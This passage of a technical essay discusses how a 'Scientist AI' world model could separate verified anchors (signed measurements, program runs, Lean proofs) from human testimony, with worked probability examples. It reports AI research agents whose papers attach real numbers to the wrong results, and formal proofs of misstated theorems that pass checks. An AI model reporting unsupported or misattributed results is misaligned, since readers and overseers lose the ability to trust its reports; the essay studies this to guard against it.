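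Bengio and colleagues' formal argument assumes that only true statements enter the dataset as observations, and relies on contextualization to ensure this. A pipeline would break this assumption if it entered every row of trial data as fact, but it can instead record the rows as communication acts and include a latent variable for whether the trial is genuine. To see how much this matters, suppose genuine trials report an effect 80% of the time when a drug works and 5% of the time when it doesn't. A positive report then multiplies the odds that the drug works by 16. Now suppose 26% of trials are worthless and always report an effect, a pessimistic figure taken from Carlisle's share of zombies among spreadsheets. The probabilities of a positive report become about 85% and 30%, and the multiplier falls to 2.9.

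Enrolling more patients hardly helps. Even if genuine trials never erred, a positive trial could multiply the odds by at most 1/0.26, or about 3.8, because the model can't rule out that the trial is worthless. Three positive trials from unrelated teams would multiply the odds by about 24, but three from one fabricator would add little to the first. According to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, journals retracted 172 papers by a single researcher after Carlisle reported in 2012 that the baseline data in his trials were highly unlikely to have come from proper randomisation. The model therefore needs a latent variable for fabrication for each researcher or team as well as for each trial.

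### Between the file and the stated number

A paper can attach numbers from a genuine experiment to the wrong thing. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied this problem in papers by AI research agents, which run experiments and write up the results. A public benchmark had released each agent's complete working directory, so the researchers could compare the numbers in a paper with the files the experiments had produced.

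They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand and set aside 45 that were not reported results. Of the remaining 211, they could trace 158 to the result the paper described. Another 47 appeared in the files only as something else, and 6 did not appear as a result at all. After weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in these papers, they estimated that 81% of the unsupported numbers were real values from the wrong source. For example, one paper reported that a method increased the number of quantum gates by a factor of 1.57, but the only match was a running time of 1.57 seconds in a log.

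Searching the files for a number stated in a paper doesn't reliably show whether they support it, since that test accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around the matching value in the file. It repeats the comparison for ten slightly different values and certifies the number only if the original value scores best. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were traceable. It missed about two-thirds of the traceable numbers in a held-out sample, so a number that fails the check may well be correct. A language model given the same evidence accepted nearly all the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source.

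These rates come from nine agents on one benchmark and don't measure how often human authors make the same mistake. People do make related mistakes, though. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an automated check of about 250,000 p-values in psychology papers, which found at least one inconsistency in roughly half of the papers. Contextualization should therefore keep the number in the text and the value in the file as separate records. A verified link between them shows where the number came from, but not whether the experiment was any good.

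### Instruments that are wrong together

Errors can also come from the instruments themselves, and experiments can share them without anyone knowing. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) gives an example from LEP, a particle collider near Geneva. For its first five years, nobody realised that current leaking from local railway lines was flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe and changing its magnetic field, which affected measurements of the Z boson's mass. The experiments on the ring all used the same beam, so comparing their results would not have revealed the fault.

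Expectations can also produce a shared error, as happened with measurements of the speed of light. Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, describes a 1935 measurement with a rotating mirror that gave 299,774 ± 6 km/s. By 1941, three measurements with an electro-optical device had given 299,771 ± 15, 299,771 ± 10 and 299,776 ± 14 km/s. The accepted value today is 299,792.458 km/s, so all four were at least 16 km/s too low.

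If we treat the errors in the four results as independent and give the more precise results more weight, the combined value is 299,773 ± 4.6. The true value is 4.2 standard deviations away. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a gap this large should occur about once in 30,000 trials.

In 1957 the physicist Raymond Birge looked back on the episode and noted that eight results, by six investigators using four methods, had agreed with each other about twice as well as their stated errors implied. His explanation was that an investigator with a new apparatus at first gets results far from the accepted value, and looks for faults until the result comes close to that value. "Then he stops!" Birge wrote. An investigator who works this way can report every reading honestly, but the published value still depends partly on what physicists already believe.

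The error came to light when engineers used the speed of light to measure distances by radar. During the Second World War, the British radar system Oboe gave systematically wrong distances with the official value, and a higher value largely removed the discrepancy. After the war, Carl Aslakson compared distances from an American radar system with ground surveys. When he could not explain the difference by faults in the equipment, he solved for the speed of light and got 299,792.4 km/s. He then learned that Mary Jane Camplair's separate analysis for the Army Map Service implied 299,792.3 km/s. The surveys could reveal the error because their distances did not depend on the accepted speed of light.

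### Treating instrument error as a latent

A model can allow for such errors by making them hidden variables of their own. Chew and colleagues divide the error in a human label into a part due to the item, a part due to the person, and momentary noise. A similar division suits instruments:

reading = true value + shared error + instrument's own error + noise

Suppose a physicist in 1941 had allowed for an error common to all the light-speed experiments, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 15 km/s. The combined estimate would still have been 299,773 km/s, but its uncertainty would have risen from 4.6 km/s to √(4.6² + 15²), or about 15.7 km/s, putting the true value only 1.2 standard deviations away. More experiments of the same kind could have reduced only the 4.6 km/s. A method that didn't share the error, such as radar checked against a ground survey, could have reduced both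 parts of the uncertainty.

Past measurements are one source for the size of the allowance. Bailey collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity, and divided each difference by the pair's combined stated uncertainty. If errors followed a normal distribution, fewer than one pair in a million should differ by more than five times that uncertainty. The actual share was 2.0% in medical research, 2.4% in particle physics, 3.3% in nuclear physics and 7.8% for physical constants. It reached 12% in comparisons where several laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected value or each other's results.

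That last figure doesn't show that blind measurements are less accurate. The comparisons covered many fields and included commercial laboratories, and some of the better agreement elsewhere may come from researchers who knew what to expect. But a predictor that used stated uncertainties without adjusting them would be overconfident in all of these fields. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, had already found that physicists consistently understated their errors. Bailey's data fit a distribution with much heavier tails, under which a five-unit disagreement usually indicates an unnoticed fault and rarely a discovery.

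In a Scientist AI, the Explainer could propose a latent such as "monitor 7 reads 5 mmHg too high", which would explain many odd readings at once. The Predictor can use this latent only if the records show which monitor produced each reading, and preferably when a technician last calibrated it. Definition 3.22 requires a source, a venue and a timestamp for communication acts but not for factual observations, although measurements need these details just as much.

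Inferring instrument error has risks too. Birge sorted the roughly 3,000 observations behind the 1935 result into a sharply peaked "good" group and a scattered "bad" one, and the ± 6 came from the good group alone. The spread of all the data was ± 13.3, which would have put the true value within 1.5 standard deviations. Readings alone also can't determine the true pressures. Adding 5 to every true pressure and subtracting 5 from every monitor's offset leaves all the readings the same, so somebody has to supply a reference pressure from outside.

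### What an intervention adds

Supplying a reference pressure is a simple intervention, because someone sets the quantity and then reads the instrument. Interventions are even more useful for learning causes. Suppose a drug does nothing, but people who exercise are more likely to take it. Half the patients exercise, and 80% of them take the drug, compared with 20% of the rest. Blood pressure is under control in 70% of exercisers and 30% of the rest, whether or not they take the drug. Even with perfect monitors, a researcher would find controlled pressure in 62% of the people on the drug and 38% of the people off it. Taking more readings would only measure this misleading difference more precisely. If the researcher instead assigns the drug by coin toss, exercise is equally common in both groups and the difference disappears.

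Physicists also intervene to separate a signal from its background. Isaac describes an experiment that measured the gravitational attraction between two tiny gold spheres. Moving objects outside the laboratory also pulled on the spheres, in ways the researchers couldn't calculate. So they moved one sphere back and forth at a regular rhythm and looked for a force with the same rhythm. The other pulls became random noise, which they could reduce by repeating the measurement.

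Randomisation also makes a record easier to check. If chance alone decided who got the drug, the groups' ages and weights before treatment should differ only by chance, and a statistician can calculate how large those differences are likely to be. Carlisle calculated that about 5 of the 526 trials should have had baseline differences with a probability below 0.01, but 25 did. Statisticians can rarely calculate such a precise expectation for an observational dataset.

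The Predictor trains on a fixed dataset, so it does not perform experiments itself. Its hypotheses are causal models, which can represent the difference between setting a variable and observing it. But the two datasets in the example could contain identical columns, so the record has to include how each patient came to receive the drug. The statement that the researchers randomised the patients is again a human claim, unless a program made and logged the assignments.

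### Are all data testimony?

A sceptic can object that every record in this chain ultimately rests on a person's word, because someone has to tell the model that a file is an instrument log. The best practical reply is that vouching for a file is different from choosing its contents. A technician who uploads 40,000 readings makes one claim, about where they came from. If that claim is true, the readings depend on the patients' arms and the monitor, whatever she believes about the drug. Otherwise, she has had to invent 40,000 numbers that fit with each other and with the rest of the dataset. Carlisle's spreadsheets suggest that fabricators often do this badly, though he can't know how many did it well.

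Provenance is a documented history of where a record came from and what happened to it. It makes the technician's claim checkable by linking a number in a paper to a file, and the file to a device or program run. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes how, for nine months, the journal Anaesthesia requested the patient data and statistical code for every trial it sent out for review. However, data with a documented history can still be invented.

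Signed logs make fabrication harder. A device that holds a secret cryptographic key can attach a signature to each record, calculated from the reading, the time and the previous record. Anyone with the matching public key can later verify the signatures, and changing a reading or removing one from the middle breaks the sequence. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar proposal. It argues that supervisors can't tell from text alone whether a language model is being honest, because training can shape all of the text, and it recommends also recording signals from the computation that the model can't independently control. Likewise, a signed log is useful to the extent that the person making a claim can't write it. The signature shows that the key's holder produced the record and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the reading is accurate, because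 a nurse can still put the cuff on the wrong arm and a monitor can be badly calibrated.

Replication addresses those problems, because a second team is unlikely to repeat an accidental mix-up or an invented dataset, but it works only to the extent that the teams' errors have different causes. The light-speed measurements looked like successful replications for years, and signing every reading would not have exposed the error. To keep expectations from influencing their analysis, some physicists now use blind analysis, hiding the result from themselves until they have settled how to analyse the data. A dataset should therefore record whether each team knew the expected answer. Without this information, a model may count results shaped by the same expectation as independent measurements.

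## Program runs and formal proofs

Anyone who has a program and its input can usually rerun it within minutes, whereas repeating a blood pressure trial takes years. A computer can also recheck a formal proof repeatedly. Neither the program's output nor the result of the proof check depends directly on what people believe, which makes both attractive as anchors. But each establishes something narrower than the English sentence that usually accompanies it.

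### What a program run certifies

In the Monty Hall game, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other two doors to show a goat, then offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three, though most people think it makes no difference.

A simulation of the Monty Hall problem gives different results depending on how the host is programmed. Suppose a programmer simulates 900,000 games with a host who always avoids the car. A contestant who switches wins whenever her first pick was wrong, which happens in about 600,000 games, so the program prints about 0.667. A second programmer has the host open one of the other doors at random and discards the games in which the car appears. The first pick is right in about 300,000 games, and switching loses all of these. In the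 other 600,000, the host reveals the car about half the time, which leaves about 300,000 games that switching wins, so this program prints about 0.5.

Both programmers may say that they simulated a game in which the host opens a door and shows a goat. Both outputs are genuine, and 0.5 is the right answer if the host doesn't know where the car is. A run shows that a program gave a certain output with a certain input and random seed on a certain machine, but not that the program models the game its programmer describes.

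The second programmer may also have stopped looking for mistakes when he got the answer he expected, like the investigators who measured the speed of light. Common belief would then have influenced the output through the code, so the run would fail the independence condition. Running his program on other machines could reveal a hardware fault, but it would repeat his mistake. A better check is for someone else to write a new program from the rules of the game.

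A dataset should therefore record the exact code, input, seed and output, and treat "switching wins half the time" as a separate hypothesis. This separation matters more when the program is a language model. Read literally, Bengio and colleagues' definition of a factual observation covers a chatbot's answer that the Earth is flat, because the answer is the output of a computation. But the answer derives from human text, so it is no better an anchor for claims about the Earth's shape than that text was.

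Some systems mix real program output with predicted output. Software agents normally test their code in a container, an isolated environment with everything a project needs. *SWE-World* (2026) describes a cheaper substitute, in which language models predict what the code would print and whether the tests would pass. Only simple steps, such as reading and editing files, actually run. A predicted test report can look just like a real one, so a contextualization pipeline needs a way to distinguish them.

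### Execution traces in bulk

Meta's FAIR CodeGen team collected real program runs on a very large scale to train Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model released in September 2025. *CWM* (2025) explains that models usually learn code as text, and that the team wanted this one to learn what code does when it runs.

The main data are execution traces, which list the values of a program's local variables before and after each line runs. For example, if a program starts with y = 1 and then adds y × i to y for i = 0, 1 and 2, its trace shows y starting at 1 and becoming 1, then 2, then 6. The team traced more than 120 million Python functions, along with the tests in thousands of software projects. A language model helped choose the inputs, but this doesn't make the traces less accurate, because the Python interpreter still determined the values.

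The team also had another language model retell 75 million of the traces in prose, and discarded the retellings whose final output didn't match the real one. This check doesn't verify the steps in between. In a Scientist AI dataset, the original traces could be written in factual syntax, but the retellings should not be.

A third source was 3 million transcripts of software agents working in real computing environments. The team kept the failures too, since a failed command still shows how the environment responds. After general training on 8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the model trained on another 5 trillion, of which traces and transcripts made up 30%.

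The team trained smaller models with 8 billion parameters to find out what each kind of data contributed. The table gives the percentage of problems these models solved.

| Data added | Predict a function's output | Find an input for a given output | Fix a real software bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 44.1 | 14.6 |
| Code changes from GitHub | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
| The same, plus traces | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
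| The same, plus agent transcripts | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

Traces helped enormously with the task they record directly, somewhat with the reverse task, and not at all with bug fixing, which also involves code. These are single comparisons on small models. None of the models had a truth latent, so the comparisons don't test whether anchors separate truth from testimony. But they suggest that abundant data of one kind may not help much with related tasks.

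The full-size model predicted 88% of outputs correctly on a standard test when it wrote out the whole trace, and 94% when it reasoned in ordinary language. These are good scores for a prediction, but a predicted trace can't replace a run, because the interpreter would have given the actual output every time.

Running a program can't settle every question about it. The team also tested whether models could tell if a program always stops, using 115 programs that do and 115 that don't. To claim that a program runs forever, the model had to name an input on which it does. For a program that doesn't always stop, the claim counted as correct if the program was still running on that input after five seconds. But such a program might still stop later, and the team acknowledges that its scores may therefore be too high. Showing that a program never stops takes a proof. For example, a program that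 counts up from 0 in twos until it reaches 7 will run forever because every number it reaches is even.

### What a proof kernel certifies

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. Its software expands each proof into basic logical steps, and a comparatively small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. The kernel should reject any invalid proof, even if the author was careless or the rest of the software has bugs. Users still have to trust the kernel, the computer and the axioms. They can rely less on the kernel and the computer by rechecking the proof with an independently written checker on another machine.

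Checking a proof is therefore also a program run, but of a program that many people have examined for one purpose. The check establishes that a formal statement follows from certain axioms. The record should include the axioms because Lean lets authors add their own. Lean also lets them write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. The instructions for *AIProver* (2026), a system that translates mathematical research into Lean, forbid both, as well as any assumptions absent from the original proof.

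None of this shows that the formal statement means what the English sentence means. Take the sentence "There are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 and p + 4 are also prime". It is false, because one of the three numbers is always divisible by 3, so the only example is 3, 5 and 7. A faithful formal version would be:

For every N there is a p such that p > N **and** p, p + 2 and p + 4 are all prime.

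Suppose the person formalizing it writes this instead:

For every N there is a p such that if p > N, then p, p + 2 and p + 4 are all prime.

In Lean, the two statements differ by a single symbol, but the second can be proved in one line by choosing p = 0. N is a natural number, so 0 is never greater than N, and an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because the second statement is true. If a pipeline then recorded the English sentence as proven, the model would assign probability one to a falsehood.

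Other mistakes are harder to notice. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0, so a familiar formula can mean something unexpected in special cases. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, anything can be proved from them.

As with measurements, the dataset should contain the formal statement and its axioms as the proven fact, and treat the claim that an English sentence means the same thing as a hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues' design has room for this because it allows statements in mathematics and code. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that makes a similar division. Ordinary software checks whether the proof is complete, and a language model judges whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper. The model may misjudge the match, but it can't cause an unproved result to be marked as proved.

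AI systems now write many Lean proofs. Axiom Math's system, Axiom Prover, ranks first on Lean's public leaderboard of hard problems, with 264 solved. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) provides a harder set of 50 theorems from one of the field's leading journals. By 2 October, Axiom Prover had proved 40 of them in Lean, and no other system had proved any of the remaining ten.

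### When the check is the wrong one

Software tests also don't always measure what people want to know. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, each with tests that a proposed code change, called a patch, must pass to count as a solution. Code World Model solved 53.9% of them in single attempts. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A dataset could still accurately record that a patch failed these tests, but it would contain many errors if it recorded each failure as a patch that doesn't fix the bug.

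Mathematicians wrote the 50 formal statements in the Annals dataset by hand and reviewed them, then had two AI models search for mistakes. The models found errors in 11 of the formalizations (22%), which the mathematicians confirmed and corrected before release. In another 7 cases, the formalization was faithful, but the published theorem was false as written because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. These cases show that even a leading journal's theorems are not always literally true.

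The same study reports that by 2 October, 511 corrections for misformalization had been accepted into FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements. That is about one for every seven statements, although some statements may have needed several.

These figures mostly concern statements that people wrote or reviewed, so they don't show how often automatic translation changes the meaning, but individual projects show that it can. For *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), the author had GPT-5.6 Sol formalize almost the whole paper over eight days. On the second day, this exposed gaps in the original arguments that several AI reviews had missed. But when the author compared the finished Lean code with the manuscript, two branches of the main theorem still relied on assumptions that the paper didn't make, and removing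 them took further work.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), on a result about quantum computation, needed a similar audit. Under its instructions, the AI agent could not solve the problem by renaming the doubtful parts. The agent had to work out what mathematical claim was missing, then prove it, openly mark it as unproved, or remove the link that presented it as the paper's theorem.

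Such errors matter most for hard problems. Suppose that a conjecture has an even chance of being true and that a system can prove 10% of true conjectures when the formal statement is faithful. Suppose also that 22% of formal statements are wrong, as in the unaudited Annals set, and that 30% of the wrong ones have an easy proof, like the one about primes, whether or not the conjecture is true. All of these figures except the 22% are invented.

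- A genuine proof turns up for 0.78 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 3.9% of conjectures.
- A proof of the wrong statement turns up for 0.22 × 0.3 = 6.6%, and the conjecture is true in half of these cases.

When the kernel accepts a proof, the probability that the conjecture is true is therefore (3.9 + 3.3) / 10.5, only about 69%. If the system could prove 80% of true conjectures, the probability would rise to 91%, because genuine proofs would far outnumber proofs of wrong statements. If it still proved only 10%, but an audit reduced the share of wrong statements to 2%, the probability would be about 95%.

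A surprising proof of a famous conjecture is a good reason to reread the formal statement, and doing so is usually much less work than reading the proof. AI agents produced the proofs and Lean code for *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), and its author checked the main Lean definitions and statements. The paper names the results that remain unformalized, and a guide published with the Lean code lists where the formal statements differ in form from the text.

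### The 722 manuscripts

In February 2026 OpenAI shared informal AI-generated attempts at ten research problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that their correctness is hard to establish without experts. According to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), one attempt that at first seemed likely to be correct was in doubt after experts and others criticised it. In August OpenAI published ten more AI-generated results, with a Lean proof for each main result. None of the proofs contains "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

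The much larger release on 6 October contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Readers had to rely on the manuscripts for the rest.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026) reported that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, but Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit.

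A kernel would normally catch a sign error in a proof, because the next step wouldn't follow. It helps less with some of the other corrections. The 14 revisions included corrected statements and clearer assumptions, and a kernel doesn't check whether the English version of a theorem omits an assumption in the formal version. The totals also don't separate formalized from unformalized manuscripts, so they can't show how much Lean reduced the error rate.

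Hardly anyone could have read the manuscripts by then, so three withdrawals out of 722, or 0.4%, is not a reliable estimate of the error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He was mainly concerned about the unformalized proofs, which were the majority. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reported that a colleague had found one manuscript unintelligible. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the results, and its reply described at least one of the high-profile ones as "a serious hallucination", but this is only another opinion and the model may be wrong.

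The formalized results could give a Scientist AI proven formal statements. It should treat the other results as communication acts, recording that OpenAI's manuscript claims a theorem. It also shouldn't count three manuscripts that rely on one construction as three independent pieces of evidence for that construction.

If OpenAI published how many arguments broke down when it tried to formalize them, the model could estimate how often this system's unformalized proofs are wrong, much as the assays showed how often mushroom folklore was right. The estimate would be biased if OpenAI had formalized the easier results first. Formalizing the remaining proofs would be better still, and may not take long. OpenAI said its model spent about 88 hours on its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid motion and 17 more formalizing and verifying it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians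 concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

### How far runs and proofs reach

A contingent fact is one that could have been otherwise, such as whether a mushroom is poisonous. Proofs alone can't establish such facts, because a theorem holds whatever the mushroom contains. A program run is a contingent event, but on its own it is evidence only about the program and the computer.

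An ideal reasoner wouldn't need the proofs, because it would already know everything that follows from the axioms. The Predictor only approximates such a reasoner, so proofs and program runs give it correct answers that it would otherwise have to estimate. They also show how reliable people are on the same subjects. For example, a predictor can learn from a correct simulation that common opinion about the Monty Hall problem is wrong, but this is weak evidence about common opinion on an unrelated subject such as mushrooms.

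Programs can help establish contingent facts when measurements supply their input. In the blood pressure trial, a program could calculate the average reading from signed monitor logs, and the result would be only as reliable as the logs and the code. Measurements can also help to choose the program. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes GIF-MCTS, a method in which a language model writes programs that simulate an environment, and a search keeps the versions that best explain recorded changes in it. The chosen program can then predict what would happen in unrecorded situations. Those predictions are less certain than the recordings, because programs that fit the same data can give different predictions for situations outside it.

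Proofs contribute by fixing the logical relations between claims. If someone has proved that A and B together imply C, then any consistent set of probabilities must satisfy

P(C) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1

If P(A) = 0.95 and P(B) = 0.9, for example, then P(C) must be at least 0.85. If a measurement shows that C is false, then A and B can't both be true, even if nobody can measure either directly.

Program runs can extend an anchor into a subject such as history. Suppose an eighteenth-century chronicle reports a total solar eclipse over a certain city, but a program calculates from measured orbits that the Moon's shadow missed the city by 2,000 kilometres that day. Thousands of observations support the orbits, so the chronicler probably got the date or the place wrong. For ancient eclipses, the same calculation is less independent of written reports. The Earth's rotation has slowed irregularly since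 ancient times, which affects where each shadow fell, and astronomers estimate the slowing partly from ancient reports of eclipses.

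## How many verified facts are needed

The number of verified facts a world model needs depends on what the facts are for. Two measurements may be enough to show that people in a region are mostly right about mushrooms rather than mostly wrong. Estimating how often one writer is right takes hundreds, as does finding a rare case where nearly everyone is wrong. In the calculations below, a check means comparing what sources say about a claim with an anchor for that claim.

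### Mostly right or mostly wrong

Agreement between sources can fit two solutions, one in which the majority is right and one in which it is wrong. Suppose nearly every resident calls a species poisonous, and a chemist's assay, which is right 95% of the time, agrees. The probability of this agreement is 0.95 if the majority is always right and 0.05 if it is always wrong. One check gives odds of 19 to 1 that the majority is right, and a second agreement on another species raises them to 19 × 19, or 361 to 1.

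The odds are this high because the two hypotheses predict very different results. If the two hypotheses are instead that the majority is right 80% of the time and that it is right 20% of the time, the assay agrees with probability 0.77 or 0.23, and each agreement multiplies the odds by only about 3.3. Agreements must then outnumber disagreements by five to pass 361 to 1, which takes about nine checks on average if the majority is right 80% of the time. Ruling out that common belief is worthless is also harder than ruling out that it is always wrong, because a worthless belief is right half the time by luck. In the two-model mushroom example, ruling out a worthless majority took ten agreements.

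### The reliability of one source

A predictor usually needs to know how reliable a source is, not just whether it does better than chance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives a number of checks that is enough whatever the source's true reliability:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the chance that the estimate falls outside it. For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, both are 0.05, and n is ln(40)/0.005, or 738 checked claims. This assumes that the claims are a random sample of everything the source has said on the subject and that the checks are never wrong. With the 95% accurate assay, the number rises to 911. A margin of 1 point would take 18,445 error-free checks.

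Hoeffding's bound is conservative. For a source that is right about 90% of the time, the usual normal approximation gives 139 checks for the 5-point margin. But even 139 checks per source would be far too many for a model that learns from millions of sources, each of which may be reliable on some subjects and not others. Pooling information across sources reduces the number of checks needed per source in several ways.

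Checking one claim scores every source that has taken a position on it. If 1,000 sources have all taken positions on the same claims, 738 checks are enough to estimate any one source's accuracy within 5 percentage points. Checking separate claims for each source would take 738,000. Estimating the accuracy of all 1,000 sources within 5 points at once, with 95% confidence, takes 2,120 shared checks.

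Sources also resemble each other, so checks on some can reduce the number needed on others. Suppose earlier checks have shown that the reliabilities of medical journals average 80%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Before anyone has checked a new journal, there is a 95% probability that its reliability is within about 5 points of 80%. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the margin is about 10 points, and the data on other journals provide roughly as much information as 63 checks on the new one. These estimates hold only if the new journal is like the others.

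A predictor can also score a source that has never written about a checked claim, by comparing it with one that has. Della Penna and Reid described this chain of overlapping labels for crowd workers. Suppose source A is right 90% of the time and source B agrees with it on 74% of the claims they share. If their errors are independent, B is right 80% of the time. The comparison requires no new checks, but it requires 1,153 shared claims for a 5-point margin, even if A's reliability is known exactly.

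### Control questions for crowd workers

A company that gives online workers control questions, whose answers it already knows, has a smaller version of this problem. The company learns more about a worker from each control question, but that question takes the place of one whose answer it needs. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out how many control questions to use when workers estimate quantities such as prices.

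In their simplest model, an answer is the true value plus a bias peculiar to the worker plus random noise. The company estimates each worker's bias from k control questions, then subtracts it from the worker's other answers. If each worker answers ℓ questions in total, the mean squared error of the final estimates is proportional to

(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

The 1/k comes from uncertainty about the bias, and ℓ − k is the number of useful answers. The best k is close to the square root of ℓ. For a worker who answers 100 questions, the best k is 9, and using 1 or 50 control questions instead raises the error by about two-thirds. If workers also differ in how noisy their answers are, the best k is about 15.

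This two-stage method scores workers only on the control questions. A joint method estimates the biases and the true values together, so it also uses comparisons between the workers' other answers. The best k is then about ℓ divided by the square root of the number of useful questions. With 100 answers per worker and 10,000 useful questions, each worker gets one control question. k can't fall to zero, because a bias shared by all the workers would then look the same as a difference in the true values. One of Liu and colleagues' datasets had such a bias. The 155 students who estimated the prices of 80 household items all tended to guess too low.

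The joint method needs many more control questions when its model of the workers is wrong. Liu and colleagues simulated biased workers and analysed their answers with a model that assumed no bias. The joint method then did best when almost half of all the questions were controls, and even then it was significantly less accurate than the two-stage method. They recommend using very few control questions if the model fits well, and otherwise using the two-stage method or a better model.

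Control answers also have to be true. Liu and colleagues treated bookmakers' point spreads as the truth for a second dataset, in which 386 people predicted the point differences of 245 American football games. Those control questions measured how well people agreed with bookmakers, so an error that both groups shared would not have shown up.

Later work used control questions to choose workers as well as to correct them. In a simulation with 31 workers and 10 control questions, *Cheaper and Better* (2015) found that fewer than ten well-chosen workers gave better results than spending the whole budget. The selection algorithm penalised workers whose reliability was uncertain. This matters because ten questions leave a standard error of about 13 percentage points in the estimated accuracy of a worker who is right 80% of the time. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible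 Gold Can Help* (2021) repeats the square-root rule for the two-stage method and warns that workers can recognise control questions when a company keeps reusing a small pool. The makers of a world model would have a similar problem if they published their list of checked claims, because a source could then be careful only about those claims.

An ideal Bayesian predictor resembles the joint method, since it infers the truth and the reliability of its sources together. It should therefore need few anchors if its hypotheses include a good description of how people come to say things, and possibly a great many if they don't. Bengio and colleagues address this by assuming, in Requirement 3.11, that at least one causal model in the class is correct. They support the assumption by pointing out that programs of unrestricted length can express every known scientific model. This makes it plausible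 that the class contains a correct model, but not that a limited computer will find it.

### Finding claims where the consensus is wrong

Only claims where truth and consensus differ can reveal collapse. If they differ on 1% of claims, the probability that n random checks miss all such claims is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. If they differ on one claim in a thousand, getting below 5% takes 2,995 checks.

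A single check cannot reliably identify such a case. In 299 checks with the 95% accurate assay, the consensus would be wrong about three times, but the assay would wrongly contradict a correct consensus about 15 times. After one disagreement, the probability that the consensus is wrong is only 16%. If a second assay with independent errors also disagrees, the probability rises to 78%, and a third such disagreement raises it to almost 99%. A sensible plan is therefore to check many claims once and recheck only those where the anchor and the consensus disagree.

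Random checks are also wasteful, because most of them fall on claims that nobody gets wrong. Suppose sources visibly disagree on 10% of claims, and these include four-fifths of the wrong majorities. Suppose also that an expert can list claims where she suspects a shared error, and is right about one in five. The table gives the number of infallible checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong majority. All the percentages are invented.

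| Where the checks go | Share of these claims where the majority is wrong | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, at random | 1% | 299 |
| Where sources are divided | 8% | 36 |
| Where sources agree | 0.22% | 1,347 |
| The expert's list of suspected shared errors | 20% | 14 |

Checking claims that sources disagree on is efficient, but it can't reveal an error that all the sources share. The expert's list of suspect claims is meant to catch those errors. An expert might suspect a claim because all the sources copied one textbook, because they all used the same kind of instrument, or because many people would like it to be true. The low measurements of the speed of light would have been a good candidate for the list in 1941, since physicists' expectations had influenced them.

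*Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Waguih and Berti-Équille, 2014) contains an example that shows how much the choice of which claim to check can matter. Four sources list where four computer scientists work. Source 1 is right about all of them, but two other sources outvote it on Michael Carey, and an algorithm called TruthFinder gets only one of the four scientists right. Checking Carey's employer would show that source 1 is right and that both sources contradicting it are wrong. Trusting source 1 from then on would give the correct employer for all four. Checking Michael Stonebraker's employer, which the majority has right, would take the same effort but leave the majority's mistake about Carey in place.

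Targeted checks give a distorted picture of overall reliability unless the predictor allows for how people chose which claims to check. In the table's example, someone who checked only divided claims would conclude that the majority is wrong 8% of the time, when the true figure is 1%. Weighting each group of claims by its share of the whole corrects this, but requires a record of why people checked each claim. Bengio and colleagues' formal set-up can include this information, because every observation has a selection variable that represents which statement entered the dataset.

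Checks must also cover the subjects the model will be asked about. If claims are spread evenly across 200 subjects, 299 random checks will leave about 45 subjects with none. Assigning checks to each subject in advance avoids this, and 299 checks per subject would total only 59,800. Meta's team traced far more functions than that, 120 million, but all of those traces are about computer programs. Finding anchors in the right subjects is the hard part, and some subjects may not have any.

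### Correcting an average

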